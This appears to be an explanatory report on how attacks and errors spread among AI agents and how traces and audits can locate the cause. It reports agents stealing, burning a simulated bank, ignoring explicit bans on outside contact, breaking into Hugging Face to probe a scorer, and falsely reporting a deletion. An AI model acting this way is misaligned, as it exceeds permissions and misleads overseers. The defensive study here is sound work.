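Emergence AI, a New York startup, ran an experiment that combined messages, shared notices and long-term memory. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) calls it Emergence World 2. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), it began on 29 June with eight identical towns, each with ten agents and more than 120 tools. Within each of seven towns, all the agents used the same model, while the eighth town had a mixture. The agents needed credits to stay alive, and the researchers had given them tools for theft and arson as well as for work.

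Most towns ran for 16 days, though Inc. Russia reports that the mixed one ran for 21. The town running Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, after its agents ran out of energy, so only seven towns faced the first attack.

| Day | Attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | Three waves of phishing messages, which promised free credits | All seven towns recognised the danger and warned others, but some agents still engaged with it |
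| 10 | A forged official memo, which claimed that human lawmakers planned to shut the towns down | No town checked the claim before acting on it |
| 13 | A search tool, openly described as the result of a hack, for reading others' private notes | Some agents read other agents' notes, but none in the GPT-5.5 town did |

Techno-Science reports that none of the eight worlds resisted all three attacks. It counts the Grok town among the failures even though that town no longer existed. The GPT-5.5 town handled the third attack well but had acted on the forged memo without checking it.

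The phishing attack did the most damage in the town running Gemini 3.5 Flash, where all ten agents engaged with it. One agent identified the attack within minutes and other agents received a warning, but the same agent later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours. Another used code from the malicious page to raise its bank balance, then burned down the bank three days later because it expected the fire to create new money. Agents that had never opened the original message could now encounter the fraud through their neighbours.

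None of the towns removed the remains of the attack. In the town running Mistral Medium 3.5, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, a Gemini agent found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again. By then the page was offline, so the attempt did no harm.

These agents can apparently recognise an attack and still fall for it. This may be because a warning adds a sentence to the agent's context but leaves the link, the promised credits and the tools in place. An agent that later looks for money or something to investigate may follow the link even though the warning is still in its context. Emergence concludes that operators should build protection into the surrounding software, so that an agent cannot run a stranger's code, pay an unknown account or save outside instructions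 to its notes. Qubit points out that Emergence sells services based on this approach, but the recommendation fits what happened in the towns.

### Why the correction failed to catch up

The forged memo reached every agent at the same time, while any correction had to spread afterwards. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment in response to the memo 78 minutes later. Agents running DeepSeek v4 Pro checked the claim and published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes, faster than any other town. Over the next five days, agents in the DeepSeek town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them by the agent that had published the refutation.

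Memory probably contributed to this. A correction adds a new note but doesn't delete the old ones, so an agent that searches its notes for "shutdown" may find several alarming entries and only one refutation. The agents had also passed laws and made plans based on the memo, which gave them more text implying it was true. An operator could reduce the problem by attaching the correction to the original claim, so that agents always retrieve both together.

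Agents can also develop an aim that nobody planted and that is hard to remove. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the Claude Opus 4.8 town decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work and received replies from four real people. The aim persisted through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions. After the researchers blocked outside contact, the agents adopted a vow of silence and sent about 81 per cent fewer messages, although they had been instructed to keep working.

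The mixed town provides some evidence that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour. Some agents that took dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted actions a day among copies of the same model almost stopped when they shared a town with agents running other models. If so, a and f in the simple model depend on the group as well as the agent, and an operator could not measure them reliably by testing one agent alone.

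The researchers ran each town only once, so the experiment cannot show how often these events would happen or which model is safest. They also designed the environment to expose weaknesses. The results are better evidence that a recognised attack can persist than of how Gemini agents usually behave.

### A rulebook and a false emergency

*Agents of Chaos* describes one case of spread through a shared file and another through a mass message. In the first, the planted rulebook that led Ash to remove supposedly banned members was in a document that an outsider could edit. Ash also shared the rulebook with other agents without being asked.

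An attack through a shared document begins by spreading from one agent to another. Once several agents rely on a document that an outsider can edit, the outsider no longer has to persuade each of them, because one edit can change what they all read. An agent that found the document harmless when it first opened it may never check it again.

Software could prevent this by saving a fixed copy of any rules the operator approves. If the outsider edited the document, the agents would keep using the approved copy until the operator accepted the change. Small corrections would take longer, but a rulebook for a chat server rarely needs to change within minutes.

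In the second case, an outsider gave an agent a false story about an emergency, and the agent sent it to a mailing list. The agent probably treated speed as helpful, since a real emergency would justify telling many people quickly. Shapira and colleagues also report that agents spread libellous claims to each other, so a false alarm may harm someone who never dealt with any of the agents.

A mailing list makes k very large. At the earlier rates, a message to 50 agents produces an average of four new spreaders, and a limit of ten recipients would reduce that to 0.8. Software could enforce the limit and hold larger mailings until the operator approves them. It would have to count recipients across messages, or an agent could get around the limit by sending five messages to ten agents each. Waiting for approval would also delay a real warning if the operator was asleep.

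### Large groups of agents

The largest documented case of agents exchanging messages during an attack occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

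The figure of 700 out of 1,200, or 58 per cent, is not an acceptance rate, because some agents may have had a reason to attack whether or not they read about it on the board. METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the evaluation's scorer worked, and agents facing the same evaluation may have had the same reason. Estimating the messages' effect would require knowing which agents read about the attack before joining it, and how many similar agents would have attacked without the board.

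Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, is nominally larger. Shapira and colleagues report that it gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, while Papadopoulos and colleagues describe interactions between tens of thousands of agents at its peak. These figures measure different things, but the large gap suggests that most registered accounts were not very active.

Neither figure establishes how many accounts belonged to agents acting by themselves, because one person can register many accounts on a social network and can tell an agent exactly what to post. If a slogan appears on a thousand accounts, a thousand agents may have found it persuasive, or one person may be behind all the posts. Researchers studying spread therefore can't use the number of registrations as the number of agents in the model. They would need to identify the operator behind each account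 and separate posts that a person ordered from those an agent chose to write.

### Using the same routes for warnings

Warnings can spread by the same routes as false instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, Doug warned Mira about a manipulative outsider. In Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematical agents, one agent that discovered the cheating alerted others privately, filed bug reports and stopped submitting proofs. According to Clark, another agent described the exploit on the public board and called the conference a sham.

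A public warning reaches more agents, but describing an exploit may also teach others to use it. Some of the mathematical agents had been trying to solve problems honestly, but turned to cheating after other agents repeatedly used notational tricks to claim those problems. An announcement that everybody else is cheating could lead an agent in that position to stop or to join in. A warning that names the danger but leaves out the method would reduce the risk of spreading the exploit.

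Warnings from the operator may work better than warnings from other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about mind viruses to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. The agents in Emergence's towns warned each other about the attack but often went on to engage with it. The two results are not directly comparable, because one experiment measured whether agents adopted an idea and the other offered them credits for following a link. But an operator's warning has the advantage of being present from the start of every session, while another agent's may arrive after the attack or drop out of memory.

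Not every agent has to be immune for an instruction to die out. If immune agents are spread evenly through the group, the share needed is

1 − 1/R

When R is 1.2, making 17 per cent of the agents immune lowers it to 1, and making more of them immune means the instruction will tend to die out. If stored memory doubles R to 2.4, the share needed rises to 58 per cent. Since adding a warning to the instructions takes almost no effort, an operator might as well give it to all the agents. The warning should not be the only defence, because an attacker could still optimise new messages against agents that have it.

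Agents also need some protection from false warnings. The invented emergency sent to the mailing list and the memo about the shutdown were both warnings. If an agent acts on every warning, an attacker can exploit it by sending a false one. A reasonable rule is that an agent can pause and ask its operator when it receives an unverified warning, but can't delete a file, remove a member or send a mass message because of it. In the small firm, an agent warned about a supplier could hold that supplier's payment until the bookkeeper called. A malicious competitor could use false warnings to delay payments, but the firm would lose less from a late payment than from one sent to a thief.

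## What must be recorded to trace an agent's action to its cause

If a payment reaches a thief despite these precautions, the owner has to find out how it happened before restarting the agents. Asking the agents is the easiest way, and most of those in AE Studio's test admitted to leaking a secret or running a stranger's script when asked. But an agent's answer is only more text from the model, and it can be wrong even when nobody has attacked the agent.

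### False reports of completion

Shapira and colleagues document one such answer, in which the agent Ash claimed to have deleted an email containing an outsider's secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it had wiped the email software on its own machine instead. Its operator opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

Ash's report was half true, because the wipe had worked. But the wipe also cut Ash off from the mailbox, so it could no longer check whether the email existed. A command's result shows that the command ran, but to find out whether it achieved its purpose, someone has to check directly, in this case by looking for the message on the provider's server.

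The next day the operator asked Ash to write a post summarising the previous day, and Ash published its false report on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for accessing and deleting confidential information. An investigator who relied on the agents' own writing would have found two seemingly independent accounts of a deletion that never happened.

An agent's report of success can also hide what it leaves behind. When Ash was asked to keep updating a file and watch it for changes, it started two background programs with no stopping point, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. An operator who read only the announcement would have had little reason to look for programs still running.

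People misread events too. The operator once thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. A list of messages with their senders would have shown this at once.

The agents kept their own notes, including daily logs they were only supposed to add to. But each agent could edit every file in its workspace, which made these logs no more reliable than its answers. Separate software therefore has to keep the record in a place the agent can't write to.

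### What a usable trace contains

A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls, approvals and memory changes in one run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches in the minimum organisations should keep. Following an action through several agents requires more than this minimum.

| What the software records | The question it answers |
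|---|---|
| Agent, session, model version and current instructions | Which agent acted, and how had the operator set it up? |
| Delegation chain | Who authorised the action, and through whom? |
| Source of each input | Where did this information come from? |
| Messages | What had each agent and person been told? |
| Tool calls with their results | What did the agent do or attempt, and what happened? |
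| Approvals, with the screen as the person saw it | What did the person agree to? |
| Memory changes | Could an earlier session have influenced this one? |

The record must identify the session because one agent may be running several conversations at once. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux read its own chat messages, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare the two. All the messages carried the same user ID, so the ID alone could not show whether one or two copies were running.

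An investigator needs the model version and instructions to rerun the agent on the same input. A newer model might refuse a request that the old one accepted, and an agent that can rewrite its instructions may no longer have the ones it followed. Even with the right version, one rerun proves little because a model's output varies from run to run.

Tool calls that the software refused also belong in the trace, because they may be the only sign that an agent was looking for a way around a restriction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published guidance on incidents involving AI agents on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance recommends keeping rejected actions and time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. It also recommends having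 people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

A log entry reading "approved by the bookkeeper" is of little use without a record of the screen she saw. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that conceals five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. When one agent's work triggers another's, each agent's screen may show only its own tools, so that nobody sees the full sequence. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, which an attacker could exploit by submitting it on a Friday afternoon. The entry should therefore record whether someone clicked to approve the request or the timer expired. These examples come from an AI-assisted list of possible threats, so they don't show how often such things happen.

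### Following a false bank account back to its source

Suppose a thief emails the small firm, posing as a supplier that has changed banks. The reading agent summarises the email, the checking agent accepts the summary, and three days later the bookkeeper approves a payment. A good trace would contain entries like these.

| Entry | Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | An email announces a supplier's new bank account | An outside address not on file |
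| 2 | Mon 09:03 | The reading agent writes in the shared record: "Supplier's new account ends 7731" | Entry 1 |
| 3 | Mon 09:05 | The checking agent changes the account in the supplier file from 2204 to 7731 | Entry 2 |
| 4 | Thu 10:15 | The paying agent prepares a transfer of $4,800 to 7731 | Entry 3 and a genuine bill |
| 5 | Thu 10:15 | The approval prompt reads: "Pay supplier $4,800. Bank details match our file." | Entry 4 |
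| 6 | Thu 11:40 | The bookkeeper approves, six seconds after opening the prompt | Entry 5 |
| 7 | Thu 11:40 | The bank accepts the transfer | Entry 6 |

Six weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and the owner works backwards from entry 7. Entry 5 shows that spending more than six seconds on the prompt would not have helped the bookkeeper. The bank details did match the file, because the checking agent had changed the file on Monday. Entry 3 shows that it made the change based on one note. In that note, the reading agent did not mention that the number came from an email, and entry 1 shows that the email came from an unknown address.

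Several of these steps point to a possible repair. It is harder to identify a single step as the failure, and software that tries to do this automatically needs the same entries.

The owner can also follow the sources forwards. A search for everything that traces back to entry 1 might find two more payments to the same account, due on Friday, in time to stop them.

Without the source column, the owner can still trace entry 7 back to entry 3, because the account number and the times match, and then to the reading agent's note in entry 2, but no further. The reading agent had opened 14 documents that morning and loaded notes from earlier sessions. The account number may have come from any of these, or the model may have misread an honest supplier's bill. The owner can't tell whether to block a sender, clear the agent's memory or find a model that reads bills more accurately.

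The owner might have more success searching the mailbox for the account number. This works if the email still exists and contains the number as text, not as an image. Searching is much less useful for a claim such as "the owner has agreed to this", because an agent will reword the claim and many legitimate messages might resemble it.

Like provenance labels, even a good source column can only list the possible sources of a note. If the agent reads 14 documents in one session, a cautious recorder has to list all 14. Starting a new session for each email would reduce the list to one, but the agent would then be worse at connecting two emails about the same bill.

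Missing provenance also makes an incident harder to classify. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI generally.) An action counts as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. If hidden text in the email had ordered the agent to change the supplier file, the change would count as instructed, and the case would not primarily be a control incident. It could be one if the agent had made the change without such an order. Without entry 1, an investigator cannot tell which happened.

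### Making alterations visible

All this assumes that nobody has edited the trace. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by calculating for each entry

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two. H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the text produces a very different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that has the same hash.

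If the thief edits entry 1 in the log so that the email seems to come from the supplier's real address, the stored h₁ no longer matches the text. If the thief replaces h₁ too, h₂ no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h₁. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

However, a thief who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all seven hashes, so the altered chain will look valid. The firm therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the thief can't reach it, perhaps by sending it to an outside accountant every evening. That copy reveals any later change to the entries before it. If the firm sends the hash at six o'clock, the thief can rewrite that day's entries undetected only until then. The copy also exposes a thief who deletes the last few entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain but no longer end in the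 right hash.

Like a digital signature, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It also can't show that the log is complete. If the paying agent can reach the bank by a second route that the recorder doesn't monitor, payments made by that route leave no entry in the log and no gap in the chain.

Records kept by someone else can help with both problems. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log shows that the log is incomplete. Ash's operator disproved the report of deletion by checking the mail provider's copy.

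### Agent identifiers and delegation records

Tracing an action starts with identifying which agent took it, and many logs don't record that. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, told NIST that people commonly let agents use their login credentials. The agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. If the paying agent used the bookkeeper's banking login, the bank's records would show only that she had sent $4,800 to a thief.

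NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* reports the same habit. It also describes the habit of running an agent on a user's computer under the user's own account, which has the same effect. The post warns about static keys and simple access tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A log may show that someone used the paying agent's key without showing that it was the paying agent. Some newer tokens work only if the holder can also prove possession of a separate secret key.

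Researchers proposed identities for agents before agents were common. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested making agents' activity visible through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discussed shared systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. An identifier is most useful to outsiders if it leads to someone they can contact, because an agent can't pay compensation.

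*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes how a person could give an agent authority that others can verify. The design links three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The design builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a person on another service without having their password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the person is.

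In the small firm, the owner might authorise the orchestrator to pay known suppliers up to $5,000. The orchestrator would then give the paying agent permission, valid for ten minutes, to make one transfer of $4,800 to one supplier. Each agent can pass on part of its authority but never more than it has. NIST's August post mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that would carry this information along a chain of people and agents.

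Delegation records would not have exposed the false bank account. The owner had authorised the agents, the amount was under the limit, the recipient was a known supplier and the bookkeeper had approved the transfer. Nobody gave the thief authority, so he appears only in the source of entry 1 and not in the delegation chain. A trace therefore needs records of provenance as well as delegation.

The value of the approval entry also depends on how carefully the person reviewed the request. NIST points out that approval fatigue undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later that someone authorised an action. A signed approval would show that the bookkeeper clicked the button, but it would be weak evidence that she had considered the payment.

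### NIST's progress by late 2026

NIST has taken up many of these ideas, but by the end of November 2026 it had published principles and no finished standard for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) began the work on 5 February and consisted mostly of questions, including how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way and how to bind those actions to a person's authorisation. The paper also proposed tracking where prompts and other inputs came from.

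NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

NIST received more than 600 responses to the February paper. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarized companies' filings to NIST on agent security and found broad support for giving each agent a unique, verifiable identity that an operator can quickly revoke. It also found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins a project of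 this kind. He also described a split between people who want to extend existing standards and a smaller group who want new ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle.

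The next step is a set of demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration project as "planned". NCCoE was still inviting comments that month on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. An operator who wants to build a trace now can use OAuth for permissions and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Carrying delegation and provenance across several organisations is harder. The February paper left outside agents from untrusted sources to a possible later stage, although NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well as businesses.

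The October guidance on incidents is further along, since organisations can adopt its practices today. It is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend giving affected parties timelines and transcripts, but a small firm attacked by someone else's agent would depend on the other side's willingness to share them. Without them, the firm would have only its own email and bank records.

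### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

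Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the automatic logs they control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The amending law postponed both articles, along with Article 14, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Like Article 14, they would probably not cover the small firm's payment system. Outside biometric identification, neither article specifically requires a record of the source of each input or the screen that a reviewer saw. Unless technical standards require more, a provider might therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that would not have let the owner investigate past entry 2.

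### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is a modest cost if the software saves only the new text at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes of text to its context. Saving only the new text takes 200 kilobytes per run. Saving the whole context at every step takes about 5.1 megabytes, because the earlier text is stored again each time. Either amount would matter little to a small firm. An operator with a million runs a day who keeps six months of logs would need about 37 terabytes to save only the new text and 930 to save the whole context. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that storage would cost about $730 or $18,700 a month.

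Saving only the new text is not enough when software such as OpenClaw compresses a context that has become too long, because the model then works from the shorter version. The recorder must save that version too, or an investigator will assume that the agent could still see a warning that the compression had removed.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a full trace of the firm's email contains suppliers' bank details, job applicants' CVs and whatever else people send. It also shows how long the bookkeeper spent on each approval, which amounts to workplace surveillance. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the October guidance with their privacy duties before an incident happens. One of those duties is data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires.

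Deleting everything after 30 days would satisfy that principle but would have destroyed entry 1 before the supplier complained. The firm could instead keep full records for six months when an agent changes bank details or moves money, and delete the rest sooner. But an attack may begin in a routine message, which could be deleted before anyone realizes it matters.

Deletion also conflicts with hash chains, because removing an entry breaks the chain. If the software stores the sensitive text separately and puts only its hash in the entry, the firm can delete the text without breaking the chain. But someone with a computer could quickly recover a nine-digit identity number from its hash by trying all one billion possibilities. The software therefore has to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text.

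A trace may also contain passwords and access tokens, which would make it a target for thieves. NIST's August post warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in logs. Software can remove them before writing an entry, but it will miss some. Short-lived credentials limit the damage. If the paying agent's permission expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in last month's log can't use it. The owner can still see from the entry which agent held the permission and for which payment.

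## How auditors find the failing step, and what audits miss

Someone still has to read the trace and decide what went wrong. The owner of the small firm can read seven entries in a few minutes, but some runs have more than a hundred steps, and the agents may complete thousands of runs before they pay a thief.

### Three kinds of audit

An audit can start from a known loss, from ordinary work, or from an error that the auditor has planted.

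| Audit | What goes in | What comes out | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction after an incident | The trace of a failed run and outside records, such as bank statements | A probable cause and possible repairs | How this failure happened, but not how common it is |
| Routine sampling | A selection of ordinary traces | Unreported failures and an estimated failure rate | Roughly how often common failures occur, but little about rare ones |
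| Planted errors or staged deception | Errors or false reports that the auditor created | The share that people and software caught | How well the checks catch that kind of error, but not how often it occurs in real work |

An owner who has fully explained one fraud therefore still doesn't know whether the agents have paid other thieves.

### Which step caused the failure?

Reconstruction depends on failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. This is difficult partly because the harm often appears long after the mistake. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12 one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16 another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and used the one below it. Because of that mistake, the system answered five instead of six at step 19.

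A different action at any one of several steps might also have prevented the loss. In the false bank account case, the reading agent could have reported that the number came from an unknown address. The checking agent could have refused to accept a note as grounds for changing the supplier file. The approval prompt could have shown the recent change, or the bookkeeper could have called the supplier.

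In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a rule to choose between such steps. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps proceed correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. Under this rule, the cause would probably be the reading agent's note.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that checking agent.

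The choice matters because each answer suggests a different repair. Better notes from the reading agent would help against this thief. A rule that no agent may change bank details because of a note would help against the thief and also in cases where the false number came from a misread bill. The owner should choose the repair that would prevent the most future losses, even if the step it fixes is not the cause under either definition.

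Experts often disagree about the cause of a failure too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 traces. They disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. The researchers rank the steps by how many experts marked them, which gives developers a list of what to repair first.

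They also argue that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate how well models perform, because a reasonable alternative counts as a mistake. This is a fair objection, but a model that names many steps will match more of the experts' choices by chance, so an operator comparing such tools should also check how many steps each one names.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for automated failure attribution, Who&When. It contains 184 traces of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the traces, or 27 minutes per trace, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

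The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. In the first, it read the whole trace at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly halved the trace, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

The paper's main results for finding the agent and the step come from different methods. Reading the whole trace found the right agent most often, 53.5 per cent of the time, but found the right step only 8.7 per cent of the time, less often than random guessing. Reading step by step found the right step most often, 14.2 per cent of the time, but found the right agent only 32.1 per cent of the time. In the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

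### Better results in 2026

DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects and chooses the step that best explains the failure. The table compares DeFA with older methods. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Data | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
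| Who&When | Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | An agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
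| Who&When Pro | GLM-5.2, whole trace at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA's 52.7 per cent and the original 14.2 per cent come from the same 184 traces. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older result, because Zhang and colleagues weighted two types of system equally even though they had different numbers of traces. Counting every trace equally would raise 14.2 per cent to about 16.5. With GLM-5.2, the three original methods find between 18 and 32 per cent of the failing steps, so the newer model explains some of the improvement. Mapping the dependencies seems to explain more.

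The highest scores come from different and probably easier data. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by adding one error to each of many successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Each failure therefore has a known cause in a run that had otherwise worked. Even simply reading the whole trace found 69.7 per cent of the failing steps, compared with 17.9 per cent in Who&When using the same model. The set also includes single-agent runs, for which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as "nearly saturated". An owner investigating a real loss will probably get results closer to those for Who&When.

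Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures and records what each agent read as well as what it wrote. When the researchers removed the inputs and the system description, accuracy in identifying the failing step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When, because its traces contain only outputs. These results are good evidence for recording inputs.

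An owner willing to read a few neighbouring steps may not need the exact one. DeFA came within three steps of the failing step in 71.7 per cent of the Who&When traces. GLM-5.2 did almost as well, at 68.5 per cent, by reading the whole trace at once, so this simpler method may be good enough. However, about two-thirds of the traces come from systems whose runs had at most ten steps, so coming within three steps often doesn't narrow the search much.

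*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two newer methods, which follow links between agents or errors, also became less accurate at naming the agent at fault in some longer traces. It suggests that these methods may miss failures that don't fit the links they look for.

Even the best method identified the wrong step in nearly half of the Who&When traces. Its answer can help an owner decide what to read first, but it is weak evidence for deciding who should pay for a loss. The results may be more useful when combined across many failures. In traces from one system, the agent that all three original methods identified most often was also the one human experts identified most often, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs.

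### What random sampling misses

These benchmarks contain only runs that someone already knows have failed. In routine work, the auditor has to find the failed runs first.

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad and the auditor reads 300 runs chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no bad runs is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

The auditor would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. Reading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. If the auditor also fails to recognise a bad run half the time, the chance of finding none in 300 runs rises to about 86 per cent.

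A clean sample is therefore only weak reassurance. If an auditor checks 300 runs, would recognise every bad one, and finds none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. For an operator with 10,000 runs a month, that rate would mean 100 bad runs a month.

Targeted sampling works better than random sampling when the operator knows which kinds of runs are risky. Suppose ten of those 10,000 runs are bad, and six of the ten are among the 300 in which an agent changed a supplier's bank details. An auditor who reads these 300 could find six bad runs, while a random sample of 300 would contain 0.3 on average.

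Targeted sampling misses failures the operator did not anticipate and can't give the overall failure rate, so it is worth adding some random runs. Fifty random runs would probably miss a fraud that occurs in one run in a thousand, but they would have a 92 per cent chance of including an unexpected fault that affects 5 per cent of runs.

### How automated auditors treat assurances

An operator could also have a model audit the trace of every run. But traces contain many assurances from other software, such as "Bank details match our file", and an auditor that accepts them will miss the same frauds the bookkeeper missed.

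Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat assurances when auditing code. They used pairs of functions in which one version had a security flaw and the other had the flaw repaired. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, produced notes about each function. The researchers then changed the notes but not the code.

Liu and Gao compared the verdicts a model gave after reading false notes with those it gave after reading true notes about the same operations. Some of the notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present in the flawed version of a function. Others were false alarms that a check was missing from the repaired version. The model could disprove either kind by reading the function. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits, using 916 pairs and 11 model configurations.

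The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67 to 79 per cent, the opposite of their apparent purpose. The alarms apparently led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, and it found it.

To compare the two effects, the researchers calculated how far each kind of false note moved the model towards what the note claimed:

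A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true note)]

The first difference covers the flawed functions and the second covers the repaired ones. A is positive when false assurances influence the model more than false alarms do. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing their first results, so they set their hypothesis in advance and tested it on seven new models. The average A was 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

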